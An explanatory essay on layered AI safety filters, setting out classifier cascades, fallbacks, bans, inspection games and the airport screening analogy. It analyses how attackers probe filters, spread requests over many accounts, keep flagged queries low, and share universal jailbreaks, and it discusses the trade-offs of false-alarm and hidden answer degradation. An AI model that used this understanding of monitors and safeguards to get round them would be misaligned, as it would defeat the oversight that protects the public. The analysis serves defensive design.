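# Designing layered AI safety filters against adversaries who probe and adapt

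## Layered AI filters and the theory of inspection

A layered filter is a set of checks, called stages, that an AI company runs on the requests people send to its models and on the models' answers. No single stage catches every harmful request, so companies use several, and someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon has to get past all of them. A stage may be a small program that reads the model's internal activity, a separate AI model that classifies text, or a human reviewer. A technique for getting past the stages is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests.

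The people a filter is meant to stop can study it by sending test inputs, noting which ones it refuses, and changing their next attempt accordingly. Inspectors in customs, aviation security and arms control also face opponents who adapt, unlike factory inspectors, who look for defects that do not react to inspection. Since the 1960s, mathematicians have studied inspection against opponents who react.

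### From the prompt to the ban

When a user asks a chatbot for help breaking into a company's network, the first obstacle is the model itself, which its developer has trained to decline such requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model Astra, on its own, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other stages would have had to stop the requests that Astra did not refuse, roughly one in twelve.

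While the model works on a request, it computes long lists of numbers called internal activations. A probe is a very small classifier that turns those numbers into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation and can run on all traffic. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, screens traffic this way in its Constitutional Classifiers++ system, and OpenAI added classifiers on activations to its cybersecurity safeguards with GPT-5.6.

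When the probe's score is high, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, a separate AI model that reads the prompt and answer together, because an answer that looks harmless on its own can look plainly harmful next to the prompt. This is a cascade, an arrangement in which a stage that uses little compute checks everything and passes on only the suspicious cases. The share of traffic that a stage passes on is its escalation rate.

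The system does not have to refuse a request outright when it is flagged at the end of the cascade. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to its Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models, and most of the requests those checks block may go instead to a less capable model, a switch the company calls a fallback. Harmless users still get an answer, though a somewhat weaker one. The fallback also limits the help malicious users get, but they learn that a check fired because the switch is visible.

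Other safeguards work after the answer is sent. Anthropic lists offline monitoring alongside its classifiers, access controls and safety training, and OpenAI has a comparable layer of offline detection. Reviewing logs can connect requests that a user has spread over many conversations, which a filter that checks one exchange at a time would miss. The review comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it may help prevent the next. Companies can also use what they learn about an account to adjust the earlier stages. For accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests.

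The last step is to ban the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026. Anthropic also bans accounts that were created from an unsupported location or that break its terms of service, and it hears appeals, so this figure is not a count of attackers. The person behind a banned account may also open another.

### Detection, false alarms and the threshold

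An automated stage usually gives each request a score and flags the request if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The invented counts below illustrate this for one stage at two thresholds, with 100 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones.

| Setting | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, let through | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, let through |
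|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 90 | 10 | 500 | 99,500 |
| Low threshold | 97 | 3 | 2,000 | 98,000 |

At the high threshold, the stage catches 90% of harmful requests (its detection rate) and misses 10% (its miss rate). It also flags 0.5% of harmless requests (its false-alarm rate). At the low threshold, the detection rate rises to 97% and the false-alarm rate to 2%. With 100 harmful and 100,000 harmless requests, the low threshold catches seven more harmful requests but interrupts 1,500 more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, most flags are wrong even at the high threshold, where 500 of the 590 flagged requests, about 85%, are harmless.

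The same arithmetic applies to airport security. *Making Skies Safer* (2008), a survey from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, calls the miss rate the "false clear rate" and notes that no setting minimises both false clears and false alarms. Waving every passenger through produces no false alarms but a false clear rate of 100%. Most alarms are false because almost no passengers are threats, and somebody has to resolve each alarm with a second procedure.

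Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company makes this trade-off for cybersecurity. Its classifiers have a "safety margin", meaning they also block some requests that are probably harmless. A wider margin makes it less likely that a harmful request gets through. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted more false alarms in routine coding and debugging.

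At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Moving the threshold on an unchanged classifier can only trade false alarms for missed harmful requests, or the reverse, whereas retraining can in principle reduce both. It is unclear whether retraining did so here, because Anthropic reported that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research, which is weaker evidence than a measured miss rate.

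A detection rate also holds only for a particular set of attacks. The 90% in the table applies if attackers keep sending the same mix of requests. If they find out which ten got through and send only that kind, the detection rate on the next hundred could fall close to zero even if the filter hasn't changed. An estimate that allows for this has to include the attacker's choices, usually through game theory.

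### The inspector and the smuggler

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. Suppose a smuggler drives a van through a customs post every morning, carrying either contraband or ordinary goods. The inspector either opens the van or waves it through. Opening it takes time that the inspector would rather spend elsewhere. The smuggler profits from contraband that gets through and pays a fine for contraband that the inspector finds.

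A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other player's choice. If the inspector opens every van, the smuggler's best response is to carry ordinary goods. But if every van carries ordinary goods, the inspector's best response is to stop opening them, which makes smuggling worthwhile again, and therefore inspection too. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. This game has no equilibrium if each player must settle on a fixed choice.

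The game does have an equilibrium once the players may choose at random. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each available choice. For example, the inspector might open each van with a chance of one in five, and the smuggler might carry contraband on some fraction of mornings. Randomness prevents the smuggler from learning a timetable, because knowing that the inspector opens one van in five does not reveal which one.

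So far neither player moves first. The inspector can move first by committing to an inspection policy, which means fixing it and making it known before the smuggler decides. Games with this order are called Stackelberg games, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The player who commits is the leader and the other is the follower. Commitment lets the inspector choose an inspection rate for its effect on the smuggler's decision, but the smuggler has to believe the inspector will keep to it. Once the smuggler stays honest, searches find nothing, so an inspector who can secretly skip them will be tempted to. An AI company is close to being a leader even if it doesn't choose to be, because it deploys a filter first and attackers then learn how it behaves by probing it.

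### Treaties, airports and ports

Inspection games began with the arms control and disarmament problems of the 1960s, according to Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir's *Inspection games* (2002). They start with the ordinary statistical test, in which an inspector checks whether data are consistent with legal behaviour. The test becomes a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide a violation. The problems they solve include material accountancy, which tests whether recorded quantities add up, and the verification of reported data. Because inspectors have limited resources, researchers also developed sequential games about how to allocate them over time. Later work applied the theory to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. Avenhaus and colleagues single out leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and keeps to it, as an idea that fits inspection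 naturally.

Multi-stage screening has a more practical history. According to the INFORMS survey, US airports screened all passengers alike from the early 1970s until 1998, when they introduced CAPPS, a computer system that assessed each passenger's risk from information such as how the passenger had bought the ticket. Passengers the system could not clear became "selectees", and airports screened their checked bags for explosives. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress required explosives screening of every checked bag by the end of 2002. The government spent several billion dollars on the machines before anyone had analysed baggage screening as a system.

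A 2003 study by Virta and colleagues, which the survey summarises, found that screening every bag added much less security per dollar than screening only selectees' bags. In 2005, Jacobson and colleagues added deterrence to the model and found that whether universal screening was cost-effective depended on how far it reduced the underlying threat. Butler and Poole had proposed in 2002 to send bags through three layers of screening, from fast machines to hand searches, and expected to handle more bags at a comparable false clear rate. Other researchers found that when the system picks out only a small share of passengers, improving the accuracy of that first sorting matters more than improving the machines used afterwards. Seaports face a similar choice of which containers to open, and the survey named cargo screening as another problem for the same methods.

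Much of the vocabulary carries over to AI filters.

| Airport or border | Layered AI filter |
|---|---|
| Passenger or bag | Request, or request and answer together |
| Prescreening that picks out selectees | Probe that picks out exchanges to escalate |
| Secondary search | Costlier classifier or human reviewer |
| False clear | Miss |
| Queue | Delay, refusal or fallback to a weaker model |
| Faster lane for vetted travellers | Wider access for vetted professionals |
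| No-fly list | Account ban |

The analogy between airport screening and AI filters is loose in places. A passenger with a weapon risks arrest at the checkpoint, while a user who meets a refusal can often rephrase and try again within seconds. A user can also spread a harmful task over several requests that look innocent individually, whereas a bag arrives in one piece. INFORMS cautions that models of this kind mostly describe average performance, while security is concerned with rare, extreme events. This caution applies to both airport screening and AI filters.

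### Games proposed for AI

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying Stackelberg security games, a well-tested family of these models, to AI. In these games, a defender with too few resources to cover every target allocates them, usually at random, and an attacker who has observed the pattern picks one target to hit. Each player's payoff depends on which target is attacked and whether the defender was covering it. These games have helped schedule patrols for Los Angeles International Airport, the US Federal Air Marshals and the US Coast Guard.

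Kim and colleagues suggest three uses:

- **Auditing training data.** Companies train models partly on human ratings of answers, and a malicious rater can corrupt them. An auditor who can recheck only some ratings should choose them partly at random and favour those with the most influence on the model.
- **Evaluation before release.** Reviewers are scarce, and domains differ in risk. Errors in coding may be frequent and cheap, those in medicine rarer and far more harmful. The game divides reviewers among the domains.
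- **Deployment.** A provider with several models of different cost and reliability decides which model handles which task, expecting attacks on the tasks it leaves to weaker models.

None of these is quite a filter on requests, but the paper's defence of the Stackelberg assumption applies directly to filters. Attackers rarely see an auditing policy in full, though they can often learn parts of it. Kim and colleagues treat the fully informed attacker as a conservative design case because a policy that works when part of it leaks is likely to work in milder conditions. They acknowledge that payoffs are hard to estimate and that an AI model has no fixed list of targets like an airport's terminals. The paper is a research proposal and does not fit a model to data.

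Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model a single conversation. In each round the defender commits to a reply (accept, reject or redirect), and the attacker reads it and writes the next prompt. The defender therefore commits to only one reply at a time, which is a much weaker commitment than announcing an inspection policy. A jailbreak gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the defender −1, and every other outcome gives both players 0. The full tree of possible conversations is too large to write out, so Han and Zhu explore part of it with a search method from robot motion planning. Their defence uses the same search to simulate the attacker, stores prompts that led or would have led to a jailbreak, and blocks new prompts that are close to them in meaning.

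They tested it on four language models. Against the stronger of two simulated attackers, with 200 queries, successful jailbreaks of DeepSeek-V3 fell from an average of 79.0 per run to 39.4. With 100 queries, the reduction ranged from about a fifth on Llama-3.1-70B to about three fifths on DeepSeek-V3. Each average comes from five runs, whose results varied widely. Han and Zhu take the small number of blocks as a sign that the defence is precise, but their experiments included no harmless traffic, so they could not measure false alarms.

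Their payoffs also leave out false alarms. A defender who gets 0 for a blocked prompt and 0 for a safe conversation loses nothing by blocking everything. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), a study of attacks spread over a sequence of requests, proves that in its own game, refusing every request is an equilibrium strategy for the defender if only malicious interactions count. It proposes maximising worst-case helpfulness to harmless users, subject to zero failures on malicious ones. Any game meant to guide a real filter needs to penalise refusing harmless users in some way.

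Other work applies game theory to related problems. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) build an inspection game into training, in which one model solves problems and another decides whether to audit the answers. The game has the same circularity as the customs post, because penalties that make the solver honest also remove the auditor's reason to check. They adjust the rewards during training and report up to 52% fewer hallucinations on programming benchmarks with a small model. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) studies a defender who appears to accept a malicious request but returns a harmless, uninformative answer, so that the attacker learns the wrong lesson from the attempt.

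The most developed Stackelberg model, in Majumdar and Chavan's *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), concerns repairs. A company first decides how much to spend on finding weaknesses before attackers do and on repairing them after a break-in. The attacker then decides how hard to search. Searching stops being worthwhile once the rate of discovery multiplied by the rate of repair reaches a threshold, which rises with the value of a break-in and falls with the cost of searching. Their simulations closely match their formulas, but this checks only the mathematics, since they describe their parameters as "illustrative rather than calibrated to empirical attack data".

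As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an equilibrium model fitted to a deployed filter. Fitting one would mean estimating both sides' payoffs from a working system and checking whether attackers respond as the model predicts. Some of the inputs now exist. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars a budget-conscious attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for a given model and type of harm. For some combinations, none of the candidates it tested was universal, so it estimates with 95% confidence that finding one, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. These estimates could serve as the attacker's cost in a game. The attacker's gain is harder to measure, and published practice does not rely on it. For instance, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) set the thresholds of the systems it compared so that each refused 0.1% of a collection of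 ordinary chats. This rule fixes the burden on harmless users and requires no assumption about how attackers will respond.

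## Describe the attacker and what each probe reveals

Before choosing stages or thresholds, a designer needs a description of the attacker in numbers. A workable one has six parts.

| Quantity | Meaning for an AI filter |
|---|---|
| Gain from success (G) | What the harmful answer is worth to the attacker |
| Cost per attempt (c) | Time, fees and computing for one try |
| Loss if caught (L) | A banned account, lost work, possibly prosecution |
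| Number of accounts (n) | How many identities the attacker can use |
| Deterrence threshold (T) | The lowest chance of success at which the attacker still tries |
| Feedback | What the attacker learns from each reply |

Gain, cost and loss together determine the deterrence threshold. An attempt that succeeds with probability p earns pG on average, loses (1 − p)L on average, and costs c either way. It is worth making if pG is greater than (1 − p)L + c, which means that p must exceed

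T = (L + c) / (G + L).

T can vary widely, as in these two invented examples. A smuggler who stands to gain $10,000, would lose the equivalent of $30,000 if arrested and spends $400 on the trip needs a 76% chance of success. Someone who wants $10,000 worth of help from a chatbot, risks losing a $20 account and spends $1 on usage needs only about a 0.2% chance.

Real thresholds are hard to measure. Martonosi (2005), in *An Operations Research Approach to Aviation Security*, notes that researchers on drug smuggling could use interviews with smugglers about the risks they would accept. She found little comparable data on terrorists, so she calculated results for thresholds from 0 to 1.

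Assigning the same cost to every attempt is often too simple. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that a flagged query costs an attacker more than an unflagged one because it can lead to slower service or a suspended account. They designed attacks that triggered 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flags than earlier ones, though some needed far more queries in total. Unflagged queries also add to the attacker's expenses, and *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that stealthy attacks can send millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of this research, objects that even a few hundred flags are enough to alert a defender. A designer should therefore estimate separate costs for flagged attempts, unflagged attempts and new accounts.

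### The carnival booth

The best-known dispute about probing concerns airline passenger screening. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a paper for an MIT course, argued that screening by a profile people can test is weaker than random search. It criticized the US prescreening system CAPPS, which it calls CAPS.

In their example, an airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. It can choose all of them at random, or it can pick the 6% with the highest threat scores and another 2% at random. Passengers know when they have been picked, because someone unpacks their bags or sends them to a separate line. A terrorist group can therefore send members on ordinary flights, carrying nothing illegal, to find out which of them the profile doesn't flag. A member who is never flagged has only a 2% chance of being searched, compared with 8% if all searches were random.

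Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a thorough search catches 75% of attackers and the ordinary checkpoint 25%. These figures are illustrative. Random selection then catches

0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29%.

Against an attacker whom the profile never flags, the profiling system catches

0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 25% = 26%.

The gap is small, at three percentage points (the paper reports four), but probing does more damage to the profile's intended benefit. If the profile flagged 40% of attackers, the same formula would give an arrest rate of 46%, and a group that found an unflagged member would cut that rate by 20 points.

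In Chakrabarti and Strauss's model, the profile ranks passengers against the others on the same flight, so one unflagged trip does not prove that a group member will go unflagged on the next. They ran a simulation to see how many probing trips a group would need. Real threat scores are secret, so they tried several assumed distributions, with 7,000 simulated attacks for each combination of distribution and number of probes. Once the group required four unflagged trips before an attack, the profile did worse than random search. At six, it no longer helped at all. More accurate profiles made little difference.

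### Probing can also discourage

Martonosi and Barnett (2006) replied in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* that a probe can also show a group that its attack is likely to fail. Chakrabarti and Strauss had assumed that the group always attacks in the end. Martonosi and Barnett added a deterrence threshold, so a group calls off an attack if its chance of success is too low.

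Their example uses illustrative numbers for a single terrorist. Ordinary screening detects the plot 20% of the time and secondary screening 85% of the time. The profile has a 60% chance of selecting the terrorist for secondary screening, and nobody is selected at random. The terrorist will attack only if the chance of success is at least 25%.

Without a probe, the terrorist faces secondary screening with probability 0.6 and then succeeds 15% of the time. With probability 0.4 there is only ordinary screening, and the attack succeeds 80% of the time. The overall chance is

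0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%.

This is above the threshold, so the attack goes ahead.

With a probe, the terrorist learns which case applies before deciding whether to attack. A terrorist who is selected on the trial run knows that an attack would have only a 15% chance of success and gives up, while one who is not selected attacks with an 80% chance of success. The probability of a successful attack is therefore 0.4 × 80% = 32%. This is nine points lower than without the probe, because some of the abandoned attacks would have succeeded despite secondary screening.

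Probing still benefits the terrorist in this example. A threshold of 25% fits a terrorist who values success at 3 and failure at −1 and has no other losses to consider. On average, attacking without a probe is then worth 0.41 × 3 − 0.59 × 1 = 0.64, while probing first is worth 0.4 × (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1) = 0.88. Probing lets the terrorist avoid attempts that would probably fail, and the public suffers fewer successful attacks. An attacker's willingness to probe is therefore not evidence that probing makes the system less safe.

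Martonosi's thesis, which contains the same example, proves that in her model, probing first never raises a lone attacker's chance of a successful attack. Whether probing helps a group depends on whether the system recognises that the members belong together.

### Several members, or several accounts

Suppose the profile flags each member independently with probability 0.6. A group of n members then fails to find an unflagged one with probability 0.6^n. With the other numbers unchanged, Martonosi's formula gives a success rate of 0.8 × (1 − 0.6^n). If the profile instead always flags either all the members or none, adding members does not raise the success rate.

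| Members who probe | Success, judged independently | Success, perfectly linked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 51% | 32% |
| 3 | 63% | 32% |
| 5 | 74% | 32% |
| 8 | 79% | 32% |

Two independent members are enough to raise the success rate above the 41% of an attacker who does not probe. But independence does not always help the group. Martonosi gives two examples with five members and a high threshold of 55%. When the profile selects each member with probability 0.3, probing raises the success rate from 71% to 79%. When that probability is 0.8, a group that plans to probe expects a 53% chance of success and gives up at the start, although an attack without probing would have a 56% chance. The second result depends on her rule that the group judges the whole plan before its first probe. If probing had no downside, a group could start anyway and decide later.

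For an AI filter, accounts correspond to members of the group. Anthropic considers "account trust signals" when working to reduce false alarms on its Opus models. If a filter gave extra scrutiny to 60% of an attacker's accounts, independently of one another, the attacker would need an average of 2.5 accounts to find one that escaped it. At 95%, the average would rise to 20 accounts, or $400 at a hypothetical price of $20 each. Better scoring of individual accounts is of limited use when accounts are that cheap.

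A company can make accounts harder or more expensive to create, for instance by requiring a verified phone number or payment card. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed measuring a defence by how many accounts an attacker must create before succeeding, since the attacker loses one account with each detection. It assumed that creating accounts takes some money or effort, but did not measure how much. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that a defence against copying a model through its answers forced attackers to create up to 65 accounts per model.

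The other remedy is to link accounts, or to compare requests across all of them. A stateful defence stores past queries and reacts when a new one is too similar to them. One such defence, Blacklight, cut the success rate of leading attacks on image classifiers to as low as 0%, but later attacks got past it. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that an attacker with several accounts can bypass defences that check each account separately, and that defences based on similarity may flag harmless series of images, such as stills from a security camera. A text filter could make the same mistake with a class of students who all ask about one assignment. Linking accounts also requires more personal data, which Martonosi raised as a civil liberties problem for airports.

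### How many queries an attacker needs

An airport probe answers one question: did the profile select this person? Finding a message that gets past a filter usually takes many questions, and researchers in adversarial learning have studied how the number grows. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer who wants to change an advertisement as little as possible while getting it through a spam filter. They made these assumptions:

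- The filter does not change during the attack.
- The spammer can submit any message and sees only whether the filter flags it.
- The spammer knows which features the filter looks at, such as the presence of particular words.
- The spammer starts with one flagged message and one unflagged message.
- Every change to the ideal advertisement has a known cost to the spammer.

They proved results for linear filters, which give each feature a weight, add up the weights and flag the message if the total passes a threshold. The number of queries an attacker needs is polynomial in the number of features, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of that number. For features that vary continuously, the attacker can come as close as desired to the most useful unflagged message. For features that are either present or absent, if every change reduces the message's usefulness equally, the attacker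 can find an unflagged message that requires at most twice the minimum number of changes. Other filters are much harder to search. If a filter allows only two messages, and the attacker knows the less useful one, finding the other takes a lucky guess or an exhaustive search.

Lowd and Meek also measured how many queries their method needed against two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker could use, and the longest run took about 6.5 million. These figures leave out the runs in which the attacker could not get started, 16% for one filter and 28% for the other. But they designed the method to be easy to analyse, and they expected that an attacker who knew the field would need far fewer queries.

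*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to filters in which either the flagged messages or the allowed ones form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. The paper showed that the attacker only needs to find one good point on the allowed side and doesn't have to reconstruct the filter's boundary.

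The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on how they measure a message's distance from their ideal one. Let D be the number of features and L the number of steps a binary search needs to reach the desired precision. If the flagged set is convex and the attacker measures distance as a weighted sum of the changes, they need on the order of L + √L × D queries, and any method needs at least about L + D in the worst case. If they use straight-line distance, the number grows exponentially with D. Finding an unflagged message within twice the minimum distance then takes at least (4/3)^((D − 2)/2) queries in the worst case, which is about 1.3 million for 100 features and 2.3 trillion for 200. The designer can't control which measure the attacker uses, so the exponential result offers little assurance.

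These numbers do not transfer directly to AI filters, because a neural text classifier need not have a convex boundary and attackers do not know its features. Nelson and colleagues point out that a real attacker may also get noisy or only partly visible replies, and must send real messages rather than arbitrary points in a mathematical space. They left open whether their methods work against a filter that learns while the attacker queries it.

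Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, studied language models directly. They measured how much information each reply carries about whether an attack will succeed. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a reply leaks I bits and the attacker accepts a failure probability ε, their formula for the number of queries is

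N = log₂(1/ε) / I.

If ε is about one in a thousand, log₂(1/ε) is about 10. The attacker would then need 1,000 queries if each reply reveals 0.01 bits, or 100 if each reveals 0.1 bits.

Tests of the formula covered seven models and three kinds of attack. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the probabilities the model assigned to its words needed about a hundred, and those who saw its full reasoning needed a few dozen. Doubling the leaked information roughly halved the number of queries, but only for adaptive attackers. Attackers who kept paraphrasing the same request without using the replies needed far more queries, and extra information did not help them in the same way.

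Kaneko and Baldwin present the formula as a strict minimum, but it does not hold in every case. A reply that fully answered a yes-or-no question would carry one bit and end the search after one query, but the formula gives a minimum of ten. The measured relationship is better evidence than the proof, but it comes from attacks on models, not layered filters. A designer should therefore use it to compare feedback policies, not to predict how long a particular filter will withstand attack.

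### What to show when a request is refused

The designer decides how much each reply reveals, and every restriction on feedback also affects honest users.

A refusal often carries little information unless it reveals which stage blocked the request. If a filter refuses 99% of an attacker's attempts, learning whether the next one was refused is worth at most 0.08 bits on average. If the refusal also identifies which of four equally likely stages was responsible, the reply can carry about 2 bits, although the attacker may not be able to use them all. Response times can also reveal the stage, and *STACK* (2025) recommends running every request through all the stages, even after an early one has flagged it. This uses some of the computing that a cascade would save.

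When the company hides which stage blocked a request, honest users lose an explanation. The checks on Anthropic's Opus 5 and 5.5 also read files, search results and stored memory, so something the user never typed can set them off. Without any reason, the user may not know what to change or whether to appeal. Developers also need to know when a request is blocked so that their software can respond. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows how software can detect a block and switch to another model automatically, but an attacker's software can read the same signal. As a compromise, the company can name the broad subject that caused the refusal but not the stage or the score.

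**When to respond.** A delay limits how fast an attacker can probe, but it works poorly against short searches. If each reply took ten seconds, a thousand queries sent one after another would take less than three hours. The highest median in the spam study, 261,000 queries, would take 30 days on one account but only about 11 hours on 65 accounts at once. A company can also let a request through and act on the account days later, so the attacker has more trouble working out which attempt caused the ban. But the attacker keeps whatever the model provided in the meantime, so delayed bans suit low-risk requests better than dangerous ones. Delaying replies also slows answers for honest users, and a user banned by mistake days later may not know why.

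**Whether to refuse or degrade.** A filter can refuse openly, switch visibly to a weaker model, or give a worse answer without saying so. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it used the visible switch for only some subjects. For requests about building frontier language models, the system card, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), described safeguards invisible to the user that would limit Claude's effectiveness.

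AI researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy within days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it said in a statement that Willison reproduced. Fortune (2026) reported that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers using the API would receive a reason.

Hidden degradation gives an attacker less feedback than a refusal does, but it harms honest users more. A researcher flagged by mistake may rely on the poor answer or spend days looking for an error that the safeguard introduced. Degradation also hides little from an attacker who can check the result. Someone who asks for a program can run it to see whether it works, while someone who asks for a laboratory procedure may have no quick test. Degradation is therefore hardest for attackers to detect when answers are hard to check, which is also when honest users are least able to notice that something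 is wrong.

A visible fallback avoids this deception but still disrupts legitimate work. Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates on routine cybersecurity work and does not recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development. It argues that the trade-off is justified for biology because misuse could be catastrophic.

### How AI attackers differ from smugglers

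Probing an AI filter costs far less than a trial flight. An attacker can also automate the search and may run it from another country with no realistic risk of arrest. Both c and L are therefore smaller in the deterrence threshold formula, so the attacker keeps trying even when the chance of success is much lower.

A probe of an AI filter leaves more evidence than a terrorist's trial flight. Chakrabarti and Strauss could assume that the terrorist was safe on such a flight because he carried nothing illegal. A request that tests how a filter handles harmful material usually has to resemble such material, and the company can record it. The attacker can probe with milder requests, but these reveal less about how the filter would treat the real one. The record helps only if the company reviews it and can connect the accounts involved.

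The largest difference is that attackers can copy a working jailbreak. Each courier who repeats a smuggling method has to cross the border and risk arrest, but a jailbreak is usually text that anyone can paste. If finding one costs $14,200, the lower bound that the AI Security Leaderboard estimated for some models and harms, a thousand people who split the cost pay $14.20 each. A group may therefore find it worthwhile to break a filter that no member could afford to break alone. Most of them never probe the filter, so limits on feedback cannot slow them down.

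Sharing also makes a jailbreak easier for the company to find. Once the company has an example, it can train a classifier to block the jailbreak, as Anthropic did with the technique that Amazon's researchers reported, and nearly all the copies stop working at once. The value of a shared jailbreak therefore depends on how many people use it before the company blocks it.

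## Work out whether detection can deter the attacker

An attacker with deterrence threshold T gives up once the filter stops more than a fraction 1 − T of attempts. The designer's next step is to check whether an affordable filter can reach that detection rate. The inspector also has less incentive to keep inspecting once attacks become rare, because inspection then seems wasteful.

### The basic inspection game

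Suppose an inspector examines a user's activity with probability q, and an examination catches a violation with probability d, the detection rate. An undetected violation gives the attacker a gain of G and does harm H. A detected violation gives the attacker a loss of L and does no harm. Each examination reduces the inspector's payoff by k. The average payoffs are as follows.

| | User complies | User violates |
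|---|---|---|
| Inspector examines | User 0, inspector −k | User G − d(G + L), inspector −k − (1 − d)H |
| Inspector does not examine | User 0, inspector 0 | User G, inspector −H |

The inspector catches a violation with probability qd, so violating is worth (1 − qd)G − qdL on average. The attacker breaks even when

qd = G / (G + L).

This equals 1 − T when attempts cost nothing.

Now let v be the share of users who violate. Examining one user prevents vdH of harm on average, so the inspector breaks even when

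v = k / (dH).

As at the customs post, neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so in equilibrium both conditions hold.

With invented values of G = 10, L = 30, d = 80%, k = 1 and H = 100, the attacker breaks even at a 25% chance of detection. The inspector therefore examines 31% of users, and 1.25% of users violate.

### Why harsher penalties can leave violations unchanged

Raising the penalty L does not change the violation rate, because L does not appear in the inspector's condition. If L rises from 30 to 90 in this example, the attacker breaks even at a 10% chance of detection, and the inspector cuts examinations from 31% of users to 12.5%. The violation rate stays at 1.25%, and slightly more violations succeed because the inspector catches fewer of them.

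The harsher penalty only reduces the inspector's work. To reduce violations in this game, a designer has to make examinations take less effort, make them more accurate, or make the inspector care more about the harm. Halving k halves the violation rate.

The result depends on who receives the penalty. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. In equilibrium, the share of passengers the operator checks equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With invented values of 3 for the fare, 60 for the fine and 0.6 for each check, the operator checks 5% of passengers and 1% travel without a ticket. Doubling the fine halves both percentages, because each evader the operator catches now brings in more money.

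Munich's figures only partly fitted this model. Avenhaus reports that inspectors checked passengers roughly as often as the model predicts. The model also predicts that fines exactly cover the cost of the checks, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual evaders recognised the inspectors in time, and that passengers differ in how often and when they travel.

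Unlike the Munich operator, an AI company collects no fine when it bans an account and may lose a subscription, so a harsher ban gives it no extra reason to look for violations.

Another reply to the paradox is that the basic game treats each examination as a separate decision, whereas a real inspector can expect today's examinations to discourage tomorrow's violations. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, modelled one inspector who plans for the long run against a population of would-be criminals who think only about the short run and are not fully rational.

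A simple model of this kind, which is not Andreozzi's own, shows how the penalty regains its effect. Suppose the odds of violating grow at s times the current average payoff from violating, and the inspector discounts future costs at a rate r. The inspector's best long-run policy then leads to a steady violation rate of approximately

v = [k / (dH)] / (1 + sL/r)

when violations are rare. If sL/r is 4, the violation rate in the earlier example falls from 1.25% to 0.25%. Tripling the penalty reduces it further, to about 0.1%. A very impatient inspector (a large r) brings back the original result.

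### What commitment changes

An inspector who can commit to an examination rate can keep inspecting even when no one violates. In the example with L = 30, announcing a rate just above 31% makes violating no longer worthwhile. The inspector then loses about 0.31 per user to examinations and nothing to harm, compared with 1.25 per user to both combined without commitment. Harsher penalties reduce the loss for an inspector who can commit. If L rises to 90, that loss drops to about 0.13, while the loss without commitment stays at 1.25.

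The inspector examines at nearly the same rate with or without commitment, but the attacker responds differently. Without commitment, some users must violate the rules to give the inspector a reason to examine. An inspector that has committed keeps examining even though it finds no violations.

Commitment cannot make up for weak detection. Since q cannot exceed 1, the inspector can deter the attacker only if d is at least G/(G + L). Below that level, examining everybody still catches some attacks but leaves attacking profitable.

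Automated stages run on every request, whether or not they have found anything lately, so an AI company commits to them almost by default. For these stages q is 1, and deterrence depends only on d. Commitment is harder to keep up in human review, because a manager can quietly move reviewers to other work after an uneventful month.

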